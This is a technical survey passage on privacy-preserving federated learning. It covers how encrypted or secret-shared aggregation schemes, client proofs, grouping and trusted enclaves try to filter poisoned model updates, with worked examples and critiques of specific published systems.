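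Secret shares can be inconsistent too. The earlier example hid the number 7 in the shares 10, 13 and 16. If a client hands out 10, 13 and 20 instead, the first two shares still give 7, but the last two give −1. With CKKS-style encryption, a client can spoil the sum by putting too much noise into a ciphertext, which still looks as random as any other.

*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) uses this type of encryption for secure aggregation. In a talk on the system, Li describes proofs that cover both the encoding and the values in it. According to an earlier version by Bell and colleagues, the server can limit an update's largest entry, the sum of its entries' absolute values or the number of non-zero entries. The ACORN-robust variant lets the server obtain the sum of the valid updates even if some clients misbehave, but the number of message exchanges grows with the logarithm of the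 number of clients. *Armadillo* gives a similar guarantee with a constant number of exchanges and also supports limits on an update's length.

### Clients that check each other's updates

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has clients verify each other's proofs under the server's supervision. Each client splits its update and its proof into Shamir shares and sends every other client one share of each. The type of proof comes from Prio, a system for collecting statistics with several servers.

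Take the update (3, 4), whose squared length is 9 + 16 = 25. Multiplying shared numbers together requires the parties to exchange messages, so the client does the multiplications itself. It finds the line with height 3 at x = 1 and height 4 at x = 2, which is x + 2. It squares the line to get x² + 4x + 4, a curve with heights 9 and 16 at the same points, and gives the others shares of this curve. They can then calculate shares of 9 + 16 without multiplying any shared numbers together.

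To check the curve, the verifiers pick a random point, say x = 5. The line squared is 7² = 49, and the curve gives 25 + 20 + 4 = 49. The verifiers work with shares throughout and publish only the difference between the two results, which should be 0. This takes one multiplication of hidden numbers, however many parameters the update has. If the client had shared a curve with the height 1 instead of 16 at x = 2, the false curve and the true one could agree at no more than two points, so a random point would almost certainly expose it. In general, a client that cheats on a condition with M multiplications escapes with a probability of at most

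(2M − 2) / (number of possible points)

With a million multiplications and 2⁶⁴ possible points, this is about one in nine trillion.

Malicious verifiers may report false results, but the server can correct a limited number of them, as in BREA. The server then tells the clients which updates passed, and the clients add up only their shares of those updates. This lets EIFFeL remove a bad update and finish the round. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out that a single client can block training indefinitely if the system can detect bad updates but not remove them.

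EIFFeL can check any condition built from additions and multiplications, as long as it involves only one client's update and public numbers. For instance, the server could require updates to resemble a public reference vector. The server couldn't run Krum or the median this way, because they compare hidden updates with each other. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, a round of training on handwritten digits took 2.4 seconds. Larger models would be harder, because each client sends shares of its whole update to all the others.

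The shares may also reveal the updates. EIFFeL checks the shares with Paul Feldman's method, which in its standard form has the same weakness as BREA because its commitments include no random factor.

A dishonest server could learn more by choosing the condition to suit its purpose. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that honest updates always meet the condition, because a client whose update fails has no reason to take part in the round. If the condition required a particular entry to be nonzero, a client's participation could reveal that its user had typed a particular word. Clients can read the condition, so their software could refuse to take part under one like this.

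### Short updates can still be harmful

A length limit doesn't restrict an update's direction. If the honest update is (0.6, 0.8), an attacker can send (−0.6, −0.8), which has the same length and pushes the model the opposite way. A proof that the update is within the limit, like any range proof, also doesn't show that the client trained on real data. To prove that the update came from training, the client would have to prove every step of the calculation, and even that wouldn't show that the data were genuine. Some backdoors work with short updates if the attacker can take part in many rounds.

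Constraining direction closes part of this gap. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2024), the server trains a reference model on clean data and sends it to the clients. Each client proves its own model is close to the reference in both distance and cosine similarity.

Both conditions are necessary, partly because of how the scheme, BPFL, calculates similarity. Square roots are hard to handle in such proofs, so the clients square both sides of the similarity condition, which removes the sign of the inner product. For example, if the reference is (3, 4), its inner product with the reversed model (−3, −4) is −25. The square is 625, the same as for a perfect match. Only the distance distinguishes the two, since it is 10 for the reversed model and 0 for a perfect match.

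BPFL's masking is much weaker than its proofs. All clients add the same random vector, which the server doesn't know, to their models. As with PEFL's reused random numbers, the server can still calculate the difference between any two clients' models, although Nie and colleagues claim that it can't infer any useful information. If a single client told the server the vector, the server could unmask every client's model. Nie and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the server and malicious clients don't collude.

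### What client proofs cost

The table shows the resources RoFL and ACORN use on ordinary servers or similar machines. ACORN's time covers all of a client's computation, so it isn't directly comparable to RoFL's.

| System and limit | Parameters | Client time | Server time per client | Data sent per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL, length | 262,000 | 157 seconds | about 20 seconds | 75 MB |
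| RoFL, each entry | 262,000 | 154 seconds | about 19 seconds | 51 MB |
| RoFL, each entry with spot checks | 262,000 | 9 seconds | 3 seconds | 51 MB |
| ACORN | 250,000 | under 80 seconds | no figure | no figure |

On a weaker machine with two processor cores, RoFL's length proof took 514 seconds. Computation time and the amount of data sent grow in proportion to the number of parameters. For a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters, even the faster machine would need almost two hours per round, and each client would send about 3.2 GB.

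Other proof systems shift the work from one party to another. Lycklama and colleagues compared Bulletproofs with Groth16, the system that BPFL uses, for limits on 8,192 entries:

| | Bulletproofs | Groth16 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time | 5.5 seconds | 610 seconds |
| Verification time | 0.57 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Proof size | 1,050 KB | 0.2 KB |
| Set-up time | none | 619 seconds |

Groth16 proofs are quick for the server to verify but take the client a lot of computation to produce, which is a problem when the clients are phones. Groth16's set-up also uses secret numbers, and anyone who keeps them can forge proofs.

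Compressing the update helps more. Lycklama and colleagues trained a network with 273,000 parameters by adjusting a vector of only 40,000 numbers, which a fixed matrix converts into changes to all the parameters. The matrix preserves lengths, so a limit on the short vector also limits the full update. Because the client sends only the short vector, an attacker can't hide anything in the compression, which was possible in the scheme of Qin and colleagues. With 48 clients, the time per round fell from an estimated 37 minutes to 3.5 minutes, compared with 21 seconds for secure aggregation alone. Accuracy fell from 86% without encryption to 82%. Spot checks on individual entries were faster and more accurate, at about 2 minutes per round and 85% accuracy.

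The overhead matters less when training is slow. For a text model with 818,000 parameters, spot checks lengthened each round from 881 to 1,114 seconds. The server can also start the next round while still verifying the last one, and go back if it finds a violation. It must not decrypt the new total until that verification is finished, because an attacker could have altered the unverified model to extract other clients' data.

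### Proofs that the aggregator filtered correctly

Proofs can also let clients check the aggregator. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) designed a scheme in which the aggregator proves that it applied a published filter. The scheme doesn't solve encrypted model poisoning, because it hides updates only from the public and the other clients, while the aggregator receives them in plaintext.

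Each client scales its update to length 1, publishes commitments to the entries and to the original length, and reveals the committed values to the aggregator. The aggregator compares each scaled update with the sum of all of them and keeps those whose cosine similarity reaches a threshold. It proves that it calculated the similarities correctly, applied the threshold to every client and averaged exactly the updates that passed. To hide which updates passed, it commits to a 1 for each accepted client and a 0 for each rejected one, and multiplies the updates by these hidden numbers. Clients can't find out whether the aggregator rejected their own updates, which makes it harder for attackers to adapt.

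The aggregator normally checks that each scaled update really has length 1, but it could let a colluding client through. To prevent this, Lesaignoux and colleagues offer an optional proof by the client, similar to RoFL's. They estimated the costs for a server machine, in seconds:

| Parameters | Clients | Aggregator's proof | Verifying it | Length proof by one client | Verifying all length proofs |
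|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 | 86 | 156 | 168 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 | 84 | 16 | 168 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,803 | 842 | 156 | 1,682 |

The estimates for the aggregator's proof look optimistic. With 100 clients, the estimated time rises by only 36% when the number of parameters increases tenfold, but in the prototype, the time for the main parts of the proof grew in proportion to the number of parameters. Lesaignoux and colleagues put the storage requirement at hundreds of megabytes for the scales they tested.

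Even when the proof is correct, an attacker can also pass the filter and dominate the average with a very long update. The aggregator multiplies each accepted update by its original length, and the protocol sets no limit on this length to stop attackers. Suppose nine honest clients send (1, 0), and an attacker sends the direction (0.95, 0.31) with a length of 1,000. The attacker's cosine similarity to the sum of all ten directions is about 0.96, which is above the threshold of 0.903 that Lesaignoux and colleagues used in their timing tests. The average becomes about (96, 31) instead of (1, 0), and the aggregator can still prove that it followed the rules. Limiting the committed length and enforcing the limit with a range proof would fix this.

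*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) aims to hide the updates from the aggregator as well. Several servers share the aggregation, and a client's update stays encrypted unless all of them collude. The result is verifiable as long as one server is honest. The scheme supports rules such as Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, with which a client can't prove compliance on its own. Kasyap and colleagues report that it runs up to 100 times as fast as Prio and ten times as fast as ELSA.

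The speed comes from comparing masked numbers in plaintext. The clients multiply their encrypted values by the same secret random number, and the servers decrypt the results. With the multiplier 7, the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and −20 become 6.3, 7, 7.7, 7 and −140, which rank in the same order. But the multiplication also preserves the ratios between the values and leaves any zero as zero. The trimmed mean sorts the entries of the updates themselves, so the servers would see which entries are zero. A server that knew one client's non-zero entry could work out the multiplier and with it the other values.

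RoFL and EIFFeL both claim to keep updates private from a malicious server. Only their guarantee that the result is correct assumes that the server follows the protocol. Kasyap and colleagues nevertheless list both as insecure against malicious servers.

### Validity proofs in practice

Checking proofs is much more efficient with several servers that don't collude, because they can use secret shares instead of commitments. Lycklama and colleagues nevertheless chose a single server because they had learned from companies working on federated learning that organisations struggled to set up non-colluding servers, even with an outside non-profit as the second operator.

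Organisations have managed this for simpler statistics. Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published Prio in 2017, and Mozilla later tested it for collecting Firefox usage data. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google used Prio to gather statistics from exposure-notification apps, with separate organisations running the servers. The Internet Research Task Force has drafted a specification for "verifiable distributed aggregation functions", which include a newer version of Prio, and an Internet Engineering Task Force working group has drafted a protocol for running them. The Firefox and Covid-19 projects collected counts and other short lists of numbers, whereas a model update can have millions of entries.

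## What can be checked from group totals, the final model or protected hardware?

A server can look for poisoning without filtering individual updates while they are encrypted. It can compare the update totals of small groups of clients, test the new global model, or decrypt and filter the updates inside a part of a processor that the server's operator can't read.

Checking group totals works well when attackers are rare. When they are common, only small groups are likely to be free of them, and small groups give their members little privacy. Testing the global model can detect a clear loss of accuracy but misses backdoors. Protected hardware can run any plaintext defence, but clients must trust the processor's manufacturer and the program running on it.

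### Comparing groups instead of clients

Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo (2021), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering*, describe SHARE, a framework in which the server randomly divides the clients into groups of equal size. The clients in each group add masks that cancel within the group, so the server learns only the group's average. The server then applies a plaintext rule such as Krum or the trimmed mean to these averages.

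Suppose nine clients form three groups. Two groups have averages of 1.0 and 1.1. The third contains two honest clients, with values of 0.9 and 1.1, and an attacker with −20, so its average is −6. The median of the three averages is 1.0, so the attack fails, but the two honest clients in the third group also lose their influence. SHARE can regroup the same updates several times in a round and average the results, so these clients may still have influence through another grouping.

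Averaging also makes honest clients with unusual data look less unusual. In a test where each client had images from only two of CIFAR-10's ten classes, Krum and the median failed on individual updates even without an attack. They worked better on group averages, especially when clients were regrouped more times.

But averaging also hides attackers. In a group of 25, it shrinks an attacker's deviation by a factor of 25 but the random variation among honest clients by only a factor of 5. A malicious update must therefore be five times as large to stand out as clearly as it would on its own.

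### How large should a group be?

If a fraction a of all clients is malicious and the server draws the members of a group independently, a group of m clients contains no attacker with probability

(1 − a)ᵐ

The table applies this to 100 clients, 10% of them malicious. The last column shows the risk to an honest client's privacy over 1,000 rounds, with new groups each round, if the malicious clients also help a curious server. The server needs mask shares from more than half of a group to read a member's update.

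| Group size | Chance that a group is clean | Expected number of clean groups | Chance that the server can read a given client's update at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 11.8 of 20 | 98% |
| 10 | 35% | 3.5 of 10 | 6% |
| 20 | 12% | 0.6 of 5 | 0.03% |

Rules such as the median need more than half of the groups to contain no attackers. For that to hold on average, groups can have at most six clients if 10% of clients are attackers, 68 if 1% are, and 692 if 0.1% are. Group totals therefore suit large phone networks, if Shejwalkar and colleagues are right that attackers control at most 0.1% of clients there.

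Velicheti and colleagues also give a worst-case limit. Each attacker may land in a different group, so a rule that tolerates q malicious clients without grouping tolerates only q/m with groups of m. In their main test, 12 of 60 clients were malicious, and the trimmed mean discarded two-thirds of its inputs. They conclude that it tolerates 40 attackers without grouping and 13 with groups of three. These limits are too high, because a trimmed mean takes only half of its discards from each end. If all attackers push in the same direction, only the discards at that end remove their values, so the limit with groups of three is six attackers. The trimmed mean still coped with 12 attackers in groups of three, but those attackers only flipped labels, and the method did worse with larger groups.

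A server with its own clean data doesn't need a clean majority. SHARE can use Zeno++, a rule that scores each group separately. A group scores well if its update would reduce the model's error on the server's data, and loses points if the update is large.

*ClusterGuard* (Zhao, Wan and Guan) takes a similar approach with 500 clean examples. The server discards groups whose updates point in a different direction from its own or whose largest entry is very different in size. The scheme assumes fewer attackers than groups, so at least one group always contains no attackers. With 20% of clients flipping labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.4% with groups of three and 62.1% with groups of ten. Only about 10% of the groups of ten would have contained no attackers, which suggests that many groups with attackers passed the filter without doing much harm. The published pseudocode keeps groups whose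 similarity is below the threshold, which is the opposite of what the text describes.

### Keeping attackers from choosing their groups

Attackers who know the groups can spread themselves evenly among them. If each of the three groups in the earlier example contained one attacker with −20, all three averages would be close to −6 and none would stand out. A dishonest server could also place an honest client in a group of its own accomplices.

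*SAFELearning* prevents both. The server and clients commit to random numbers before revealing them, and these numbers together determine the groups. Each client masks its update with only a few neighbours in its group. The server alters the public keys it passes between neighbours, so two attackers can't compare keys to discover that they share a group unless they are neighbours.

In ClusterGuard, every client broadcasts a random number with a proof, and the combined numbers determine the groups. In the detailed construction, the proof shows only that the client signed the number, so the last client to broadcast could try many numbers until it found groups it liked. The protocol summary describes a safer version, in which each client's secret key and the round number determine its random number.

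SAFELearning also hides the low-order digits of each group's total from the server, using a second set of masks that cancel only in the overall total. If the group totals are 37, 52 and 9,412 and the masks cover the last two digits, the server sees roughly 0, 0 and 9,400. It can spot a heavily scaled update, but a small shift stays hidden in the masked digits. SAFELearning argues that a backdoor needs a certain minimum scaling to work.

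They also claim that the visible digits reveal no more than the global model does. In their proof, they compare two upper limits on the probability that a client's value lies far from the published result, and choose the number of digits that makes the limits equal on average. Equal upper limits don't show that the actual leakage is equal, and the server sees the digits in addition to the global model.

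The server filters the groups by measuring each group's distance from the current global model. If these distances vary much more than in recent rounds, it replaces the farthest group's result with the current model and checks again. In tests with 1,000 clients in 27 groups, this removed backdoors when there were few attackers. When attackers outnumbered groups, the server replaced most groups' results and training stalled. Attackers can therefore stop training even if they make up slightly under 3% of clients, because only about 36% of 37-client groups then contain no attackers.

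### What repeated regrouping reveals

Every new grouping gives the server more equations for the same unknown updates. Suppose four clients hold the values 4, 7, 2 and 5, and the server groups them in pairs:

| Grouping | First total | Second total |
|---|---|---|
| Clients 1 and 2, clients 3 and 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Clients 1 and 3, clients 2 and 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Clients 1 and 4, clients 2 and 3 | 9 | 9 |

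After two groupings, several sets of values still fit the totals. After three, the server can add the totals for clients 1 and 2 and for clients 1 and 3, subtract the total for clients 2 and 3, and halve the result. This gives (11 + 6 − 9) / 2 = 4, the first client's value, and the server can then find the other two by subtraction.

Splitting the clients into c groups R times gives at most R(c − 1) + 1 independent equations, because the group totals add up to the same sum each time. For 60 clients in 20 groups, four groupings can be enough to solve for every update. SHARE's experiments use ten groupings by default, which give up to 191 equations for 60 unknowns. With that many, a server could almost certainly work out every client's update without breaking the protocol. Velicheti and colleagues acknowledge that the risk grows with each regrouping, and report that a single grouping often works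 well.

The same problem can arise over several training rounds, even with ordinary secure aggregation. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler et al., 2021) gives an example in which clients 1, 2 and 3 take part in one round and only clients 1 and 2 in the next. If the clients' models have barely changed, the server can subtract the second total from the first to get approximately client 3's model. When clients are selected at random, the server can eventually reconstruct all their models, in a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of clients.

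This calculation assumes the worst case, in which local models don't change at all. Local models change little once training has nearly converged, and a dishonest server can create the same effect earlier by repeatedly sending out the same global model. So and colleagues propose selecting clients in fixed batches, so that the server never learns more than a batch's total. This slows training because fewer clients can take part in each round. Fixed batches would also weaken defences like SHARE, because an honest client in the same batch as an attacker could never be separated from it.

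### Overlapping groups and two servers

The two-server scheme LSFL compares each client's update with an average. *DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) shows how one dishonest client can expose all the others. Each LSFL client adds random noise to its update for Server A and subtracts the same noise for Server B. If client 1 has update 4 and noise 10, it sends 14 to A and −6 to B. If client 2 has update 7 and noise −3, it sends 4 to A and 10 to B.

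Server B halves each of its pieces, subtracts the average update, 5.5, and sends the results, −8.5 for client 1 and −0.5 for client 2, to Server A. The second result is 8 larger than the first, so client 2's piece is 16 larger than client 1's. If client 1 reveals to Server A that its piece was −6, Server A can calculate that client 2's was 10. Server A then averages 10 with the piece it already holds from client 2, 4, to get client 2's update, 7.

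DSFL replaces these individual comparisons with overlapping groups. Server A adds up its pieces for each group and sends the totals to Server B. Server B completes the totals and measures how far each group's average is from the overall average. A client's score is the sum of its groups' distances. The servers keep the clients whose scores are closest to the median.

This score depends on how many groups a client belongs to. In Herath and colleagues' ten-client example, one client is in three small groups and another is in only one. If all the small groups were equally far from the average, the first client's score would be three times the second's, even if both were honest. Using the average distance instead of the sum would correct this.

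The group totals can also leak a single client's update, although Herath and colleagues argue that the servers can't recover individual updates because there are fewer groups than clients. Server B learns the total of all clients' updates and later the total of the selected ones. With ten clients and an expected 10% of attackers, DSFL keeps nine, so the difference between the two totals is the rejected client's complete update. That client could be an honest one with unusual data.

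*PDSA-FL* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) groups clients by similarity and hides their models by splitting the parameters at random. If malicious updates resemble each other, grouping by similarity could concentrate the attackers in a few groups and leave more groups clean than random grouping would. As in MUDGUARD, it could also expose an honest client that is placed in a group of attackers.

### Testing the global model

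Secure aggregation leaves the new global model readable, so the server can test it on data the clients didn't train on. If accuracy falls sharply, the server returns to the previous model. This works against noise, reversed updates and other attacks that ruin the model, and adds almost no work for the clients.

Smaller drops in accuracy are harder to detect. If a model is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy on 500 examples has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. An attack that lowers accuracy by 0.1 points per round would be too small to detect from one round to the next, but could lower it by 5 points after 50 rounds. Comparing the model with much older versions would help, but the operator would then have to discard many rounds of training. Testing on ordinary data also misses backdoors, as noted earlier.

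The server could also limit the length of the total update without reading individual updates, but this shrinks the honest contribution along with the malicious one. If nine honest clients send (1, 0) and an attacker sends (0, 1,000), the total is (9, 1,000). Shortening it to length 9 gives about (0.08, 9.0), which still points almost exactly in the attacker's direction. Adding random noise to the model can weaken a small backdoor, but noise strong enough to counter an update of unlimited size would ruin the model.

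A failed test, like an abnormal total, doesn't identify the attacker, but over many rounds the server can look for clients that keep appearing in rounds that fail. Suppose 1% of clients are malicious, attack every time and always cause a visible failure. With 100 clients per round, about 63% of rounds fail. After taking part in ten rounds, an attacker will have been in ten failed rounds, as will only about 1% of honest clients who took part in the same number.

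An attacker can evade this method by attacking only occasionally. The method also needs clients to take part repeatedly and in different combinations. A phone in a network of a billion may rarely be selected, while in a hospital consortium every member takes part in every round, so all members have the same record. Until the server has excluded the attackers, it loses most of its training rounds.

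### When the model stays encrypted

Some systems also encrypt the global model, so the server can't test it directly. One of them, POSEIDON, keeps the model encrypted throughout training, and its paper suggests adding noise to each prediction before decrypting it. Each prediction still reveals a little more about the training data, which limits how often anyone can use the model.

*Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) instead adds noise to a copy of the model and releases that copy for inspection, while training continues with the encrypted original. Anyone can test a released copy as often as they like without revealing more, because all the tests use the same noisy numbers.

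Each new copy reveals more. Differential privacy measures this with ε, and the values for several releases add up in the standard worst-case calculation, so ten copies with ε = 0.5 each have a combined ε of 5. Yıldırım and colleagues found that privacy was stronger when inspections were less frequent.

On the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, their method reached a test loss (the model's error; lower is better) of 1.09, compared with 2.37 when clients added noise to every update during training. They estimated ε at 4.32 for their method and 7.26 for the alternative. Leaving aside δ, these values mean that one person's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 75 with their method and 1,400 with the alternative. Both are weak protection, and the true leak could be larger because the estimates are based on how well one attack could tell whether someone's data were used in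 training, and a better attack might do so more reliably.

A noisy copy has the same limits as a readable global model for detecting poisoning, and the noise can also hide a small drop in accuracy. To undo an attack, the server would have to store earlier encrypted models, and it would lose all training since the last good copy. Inspecting every round would reduce that loss but reveal more about the data.

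### Filtering inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that other software on the same machine can't read, including software run by the machine's owner. The enclave can decrypt updates and apply Krum, FLTrust or any other plaintext defence at close to normal speed. Clients first need to know that they are sending their updates to the right program. Remote attestation provides this check:

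1. The processor computes a hash of the program in the enclave, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The program creates a key pair and keeps the secret key inside the enclave.
3. The processor signs the hash and the public key with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
4. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a published program.
5. If both are correct, the client encrypts its update with the public key.

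Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. Someone has to inspect the published code and confirm that it produces the attested hash. The program's output can also reveal clients' updates. Krum publishes one client's complete update, and with a summed total, an operator could fill a round with 99 fake clients and one real one, then subtract the fake updates. The operator might also restart the enclave, submit the same encrypted updates with one left out, and compare the two totals. To prevent both attacks, the program has to verify clients and keep a reliable record of the updates it has already used.

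The operator may also learn from side channels, which are observable effects of how the program runs. For example, an enclave might skip zeros to save time when adding up updates for a text model. The operator can't read the numbers, but may be able to see which parts of memory the program uses, and therefore which words a client typed. The program can avoid this by processing every entry in the same order for every client. Computing a median would then require a fixed sequence of comparisons, as it does with secret shares, but each comparison takes far less computation in plaintext.

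Flaws in the processor can undermine attestation. The Foreshadow attack, published in 2018, extracted attestation keys from Intel's SGX enclaves. With such a key, an attacker can falsely attest that a program is running in an enclave, and clients would then send readable model updates to an ordinary computer. Intel released patches against Foreshadow, but clients still depend on the operator to install them and on the manufacturer to revoke exposed keys. The WireTap attack of 2025 extracted an SGX attestation key with a device attached to the server's memory. Such physical attacks matter particularly in federated learning because the enclave is meant to protect clients from the operator, who usually has physical access to the machine or hires a cloud company that does.

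SEAR is a federated learning design that uses enclaves. Herath and colleagues criticise it for depending on special hardware and being difficult to scale. Google has used enclaves to find words missing from its Gboard keyboard's dictionary, but this task involves counting words and doesn't require the enclave to filter model updates.

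## How well do the filters hold up against adaptive attackers and uneven data?

Apart from small rounding errors, an encrypted filter computes the same result as its plaintext version, so it has the same weaknesses. An update that gets past plaintext Krum will also get past encrypted Krum.

In published tests, the more effective encrypted filters withstood crude attacks by 30% of clients on small image datasets, even when data differed between clients. Few researchers have tested the filters against adaptive attacks, which are harder to withstand because they use knowledge of the defence or of the honest updates.

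### How encryption affects a filter's decisions

Rounding matters only when a score is very close to the threshold. Lesaignoux and colleagues store numbers with a fixed number λ of binary digits after the point and round the threshold to the nearest such number. This shifts the threshold by at most 2^(−λ−1), or about 0.000008 with 16 digits, which is too little to help an attacker. The compression in ABBR causes larger errors, so an attacker whose score is somewhat beyond the threshold may pass.

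Results from plaintext research therefore also apply to encrypted filters. For example, encrypting the plaintext defences that the XFED attack got past would not have stopped it. An encrypted filter can also be weaker than its plaintext version if clients can lie about the lengths of their updates or exploit wrap-around arithmetic.

### Accuracy under attack

*BPFLH* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares its own encrypted filter with eight other defences, using small convolutional networks trained with 100 clients for 100 rounds. The table shows accuracy on non-IID data, first without an attack and then with 30% of clients malicious. Krum and FLTrust are plaintext rules, but their results are a rough guide to Lancelot, which can run Krum under encryption, and RFLPA, which uses FLTrust's rule. PEFL and ShieldFL date from 2021 and 2022.

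| Defence | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, label flipping | MNIST, model poisoning | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, label flipping | CIFAR-10, model poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 97.7% | 63.6% | 18.4% | 60.6% | 40.7% | 11.3% |
| Krum | 96.5% | 75.5% | 55.8% | 53.6% | 31.1% | 23.8% |
| PEFL | 96.5% | 75.1% | 68.0% | 50.3% | 29.0% | 42.0% |
| FLTrust | 95.6% | 94.2% | 93.5% | 55.6% | 53.2% | 51.7% |
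| ShieldFL | 97.3% | 93.5% | 95.9% | 55.7% | 52.5% | 54.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 97.8% | 93.0% | 97.1% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 54.3% |
| BPFLH | 97.9% | 97.2% | 97.3% | 60.7% | 59.6% | 59.0% |

BPFLH lost less than 2 percentage points under each attack. PEFL and Krum did worse than plain averaging when attackers flipped labels on CIFAR-10, and PEFL lost 10 points even without an attack.

Large gains over plain averaging are easy to achieve when an attack ruins the average. In 2022, Ma and colleagues claimed that ShieldFL improved accuracy by 30% to 80% in tests on MNIST, KDDCup99 (records of network connections) and Amazon (product reviews). In the later comparison by Zhu and colleagues, ShieldFL gained 77 points over plain averaging against model poisoning on MNIST, while the trimmed mean, a plaintext rule from 2018, gained 79.

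Small differences in the table may be due to chance. With label flipping on CIFAR-10, BPFLH's accuracy rose from 58.5% to 59.6% as the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 30%. Zhu and colleagues also report some experiments twice, with different results. For a simpler network on non-IID MNIST data with 30% of clients flipping labels, they give the accuracy of plain averaging as 94.0% in one place and 82.7% in another. With IID data, the two figures are 94.32% and 74.32%, a difference that looks like a typing error.

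Lu tested SRFed with 20 clients, up to half of them malicious. Attackers relabelled zeros as fours in MNIST and airplanes as deer in CIFAR-10. When half the clients were malicious and the MNIST data were very uneven, the six methods compared with SRFed still had an overall accuracy above 80% but recognised almost none of the zeros, while SRFed recognised 70%. Zeros make up about a tenth of the test images, so a model can misread every zero and still be right almost 90% of the time. Zhu and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which could hide a similar failure.

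On CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data, SRFed recognised at least 70% of the airplanes, while the other methods' recognition rates fell towards zero as the share of attackers grew. SRFed also did worse when the data were very uneven, but it still outperformed the others.

Lesaignoux and colleagues report an average accuracy loss below 4% across their tests. Filtering was easier in one respect, because their aggregator reads the updates in plaintext.

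### Why honest clients can look malicious

Filters look for updates that differ from the rest, but updates also differ when clients have different kinds of data. Zhu and colleagues give the example of hospitals that specialise. If nine hospitals treat mostly heart patients and a tenth treats mostly bone injuries, the tenth will send an unusual update even though it is honest. A filter might reject it in every round, and the model would learn little about bone injuries. If those patients make up 10% of the test data and accuracy for them falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 4 points.

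Uneven data also force the operator to loosen the filter. Imagine that each honest update consists of a shared part of length 1 and a part of length v that is specific to the client. If the specific parts are at right angles to the shared part and to each other, and there are many clients, an honest update's cosine similarity to the average is about

1 / √(1 + v²)

The similarity to the average is 0.89 with fairly similar data and v = 0.5, but 0.32 with very different data and v = 3. A filter that accepts a similarity of 0.32 also accepts an attacker's update that points almost entirely in a harmful direction, because the component at right angles to the average can be 95% of the update's length. With a limit of 0.89, that component can be at most about 45% of the length.

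Researchers usually create uneven data by dividing the classes among clients at random, using a Dirichlet distribution whose parameter controls how uneven the shares are. With ten classes and a parameter of 0.2, which Zhu and colleagues and Lu both used, a client's data are about as varied as data split equally among 2.5 classes. Lu's milder setting for MNIST, 0.8, is equivalent to about five classes.

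Switching from IID to non-IID data reduced accuracy far more with some filters than with others. When 30% of clients poisoned their models on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 55.8% to 23.8% with Krum and from 59.0% to 42.0% with PEFL, but only from 57.1% to 54.0% with ShieldFL and from 59.3% to 59.0% with BPFLH.

A filter can exclude many honest clients even when nobody attacks. DDFed keeps only clients that score above the mean, which is about half of them if the scores are evenly spread. Lesaignoux and colleagues offer a similar threshold and acknowledge that it could exclude up to half of the honest clients, so they add an optional test of whether the clients should be divided into two groups at all.

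### BPFLH ignores the direction of each change

BPFLH compares updates with a measure that ecologists use to compare the numbers of each species at two sites, the Bray–Curtis dissimilarity. Species counts can't be negative, but the entries of an update can, so BPFLH first removes their signs. For updates a and b, it calculates

Σₖ | |aₖ| − |bₖ| | / Σₖ (|aₖ| + |bₖ|)

The result ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to 1. Each client's score is its average dissimilarity to all the others, so a high score is suspicious. BPFLH rejects clients whose score exceeds the median by more than m standard deviations, with m between 0 and 1. If honest scores follow a bell curve, this rule rejects at least 16% of honest clients in a round without an attack.

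The following examples compare three updates with the honest update (0.6, 0.8):

| Other update | Calculation | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, (0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 / 2.8 | 0.14 |
| Ten times as long, (6, 8) | 12.6 / 15.4 | 0.82 |
| Reversed, (−0.6, −0.8) | 0 / 2.8 | 0 |

BPFLH therefore detects the enlarged update but treats the reversed one as a perfect match. If 30% of clients sent reversed updates of normal length, the model would move only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times as far as it would with honest clients alone. Attackers could do more damage by making their updates slightly longer than honest ones.

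Zhu and colleagues attribute BPFLH's success on uneven data to comparing updates entry by entry. That can't be the whole explanation, because Krum's squared distance also adds up differences between individual entries. Ignoring the signs probably contributes. If two honest clients send (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) because their data differ, their cosine similarity is −1, the lowest possible value, but their Bray–Curtis dissimilarity is 0. BPFLH accepts such clients for the same reason it accepts a reversed update.

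The proof that BPFLH resists attacks doesn't cover sign-reversed updates. It assumes that an effective malicious update is much larger than an honest one in every entry, which is true of crude attacks but not of sign reversal or small shifts.

An attacker may not need to resemble an honest client. Each client encrypts its update and a second copy with the signs removed. The servers use the second copy to filter updates and the first to compute the average. In their privacy proof, Zhu and colleagues list what the two servers see, and nothing on the list would reveal whether the copies match. A malicious client could therefore send an enormous update with a harmless second copy. To detect this, the servers could check under encryption that the squares of the two copies are equal.

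The filter also reveals more than the scores. One server stores the encrypted updates, and the other has the key. To calculate the absolute differences, the storage server multiplies each difference by a secret random number, and the key-holding server decrypts the result and reports the sign of every entry. The storage server thus learns which of any two clients had the larger value for each parameter. Zhu and colleagues consider this harmless because it doesn't reveal the values themselves. But a storage server that controlled some clients could choose their entries and learn whether another client's entry was larger or smaller.

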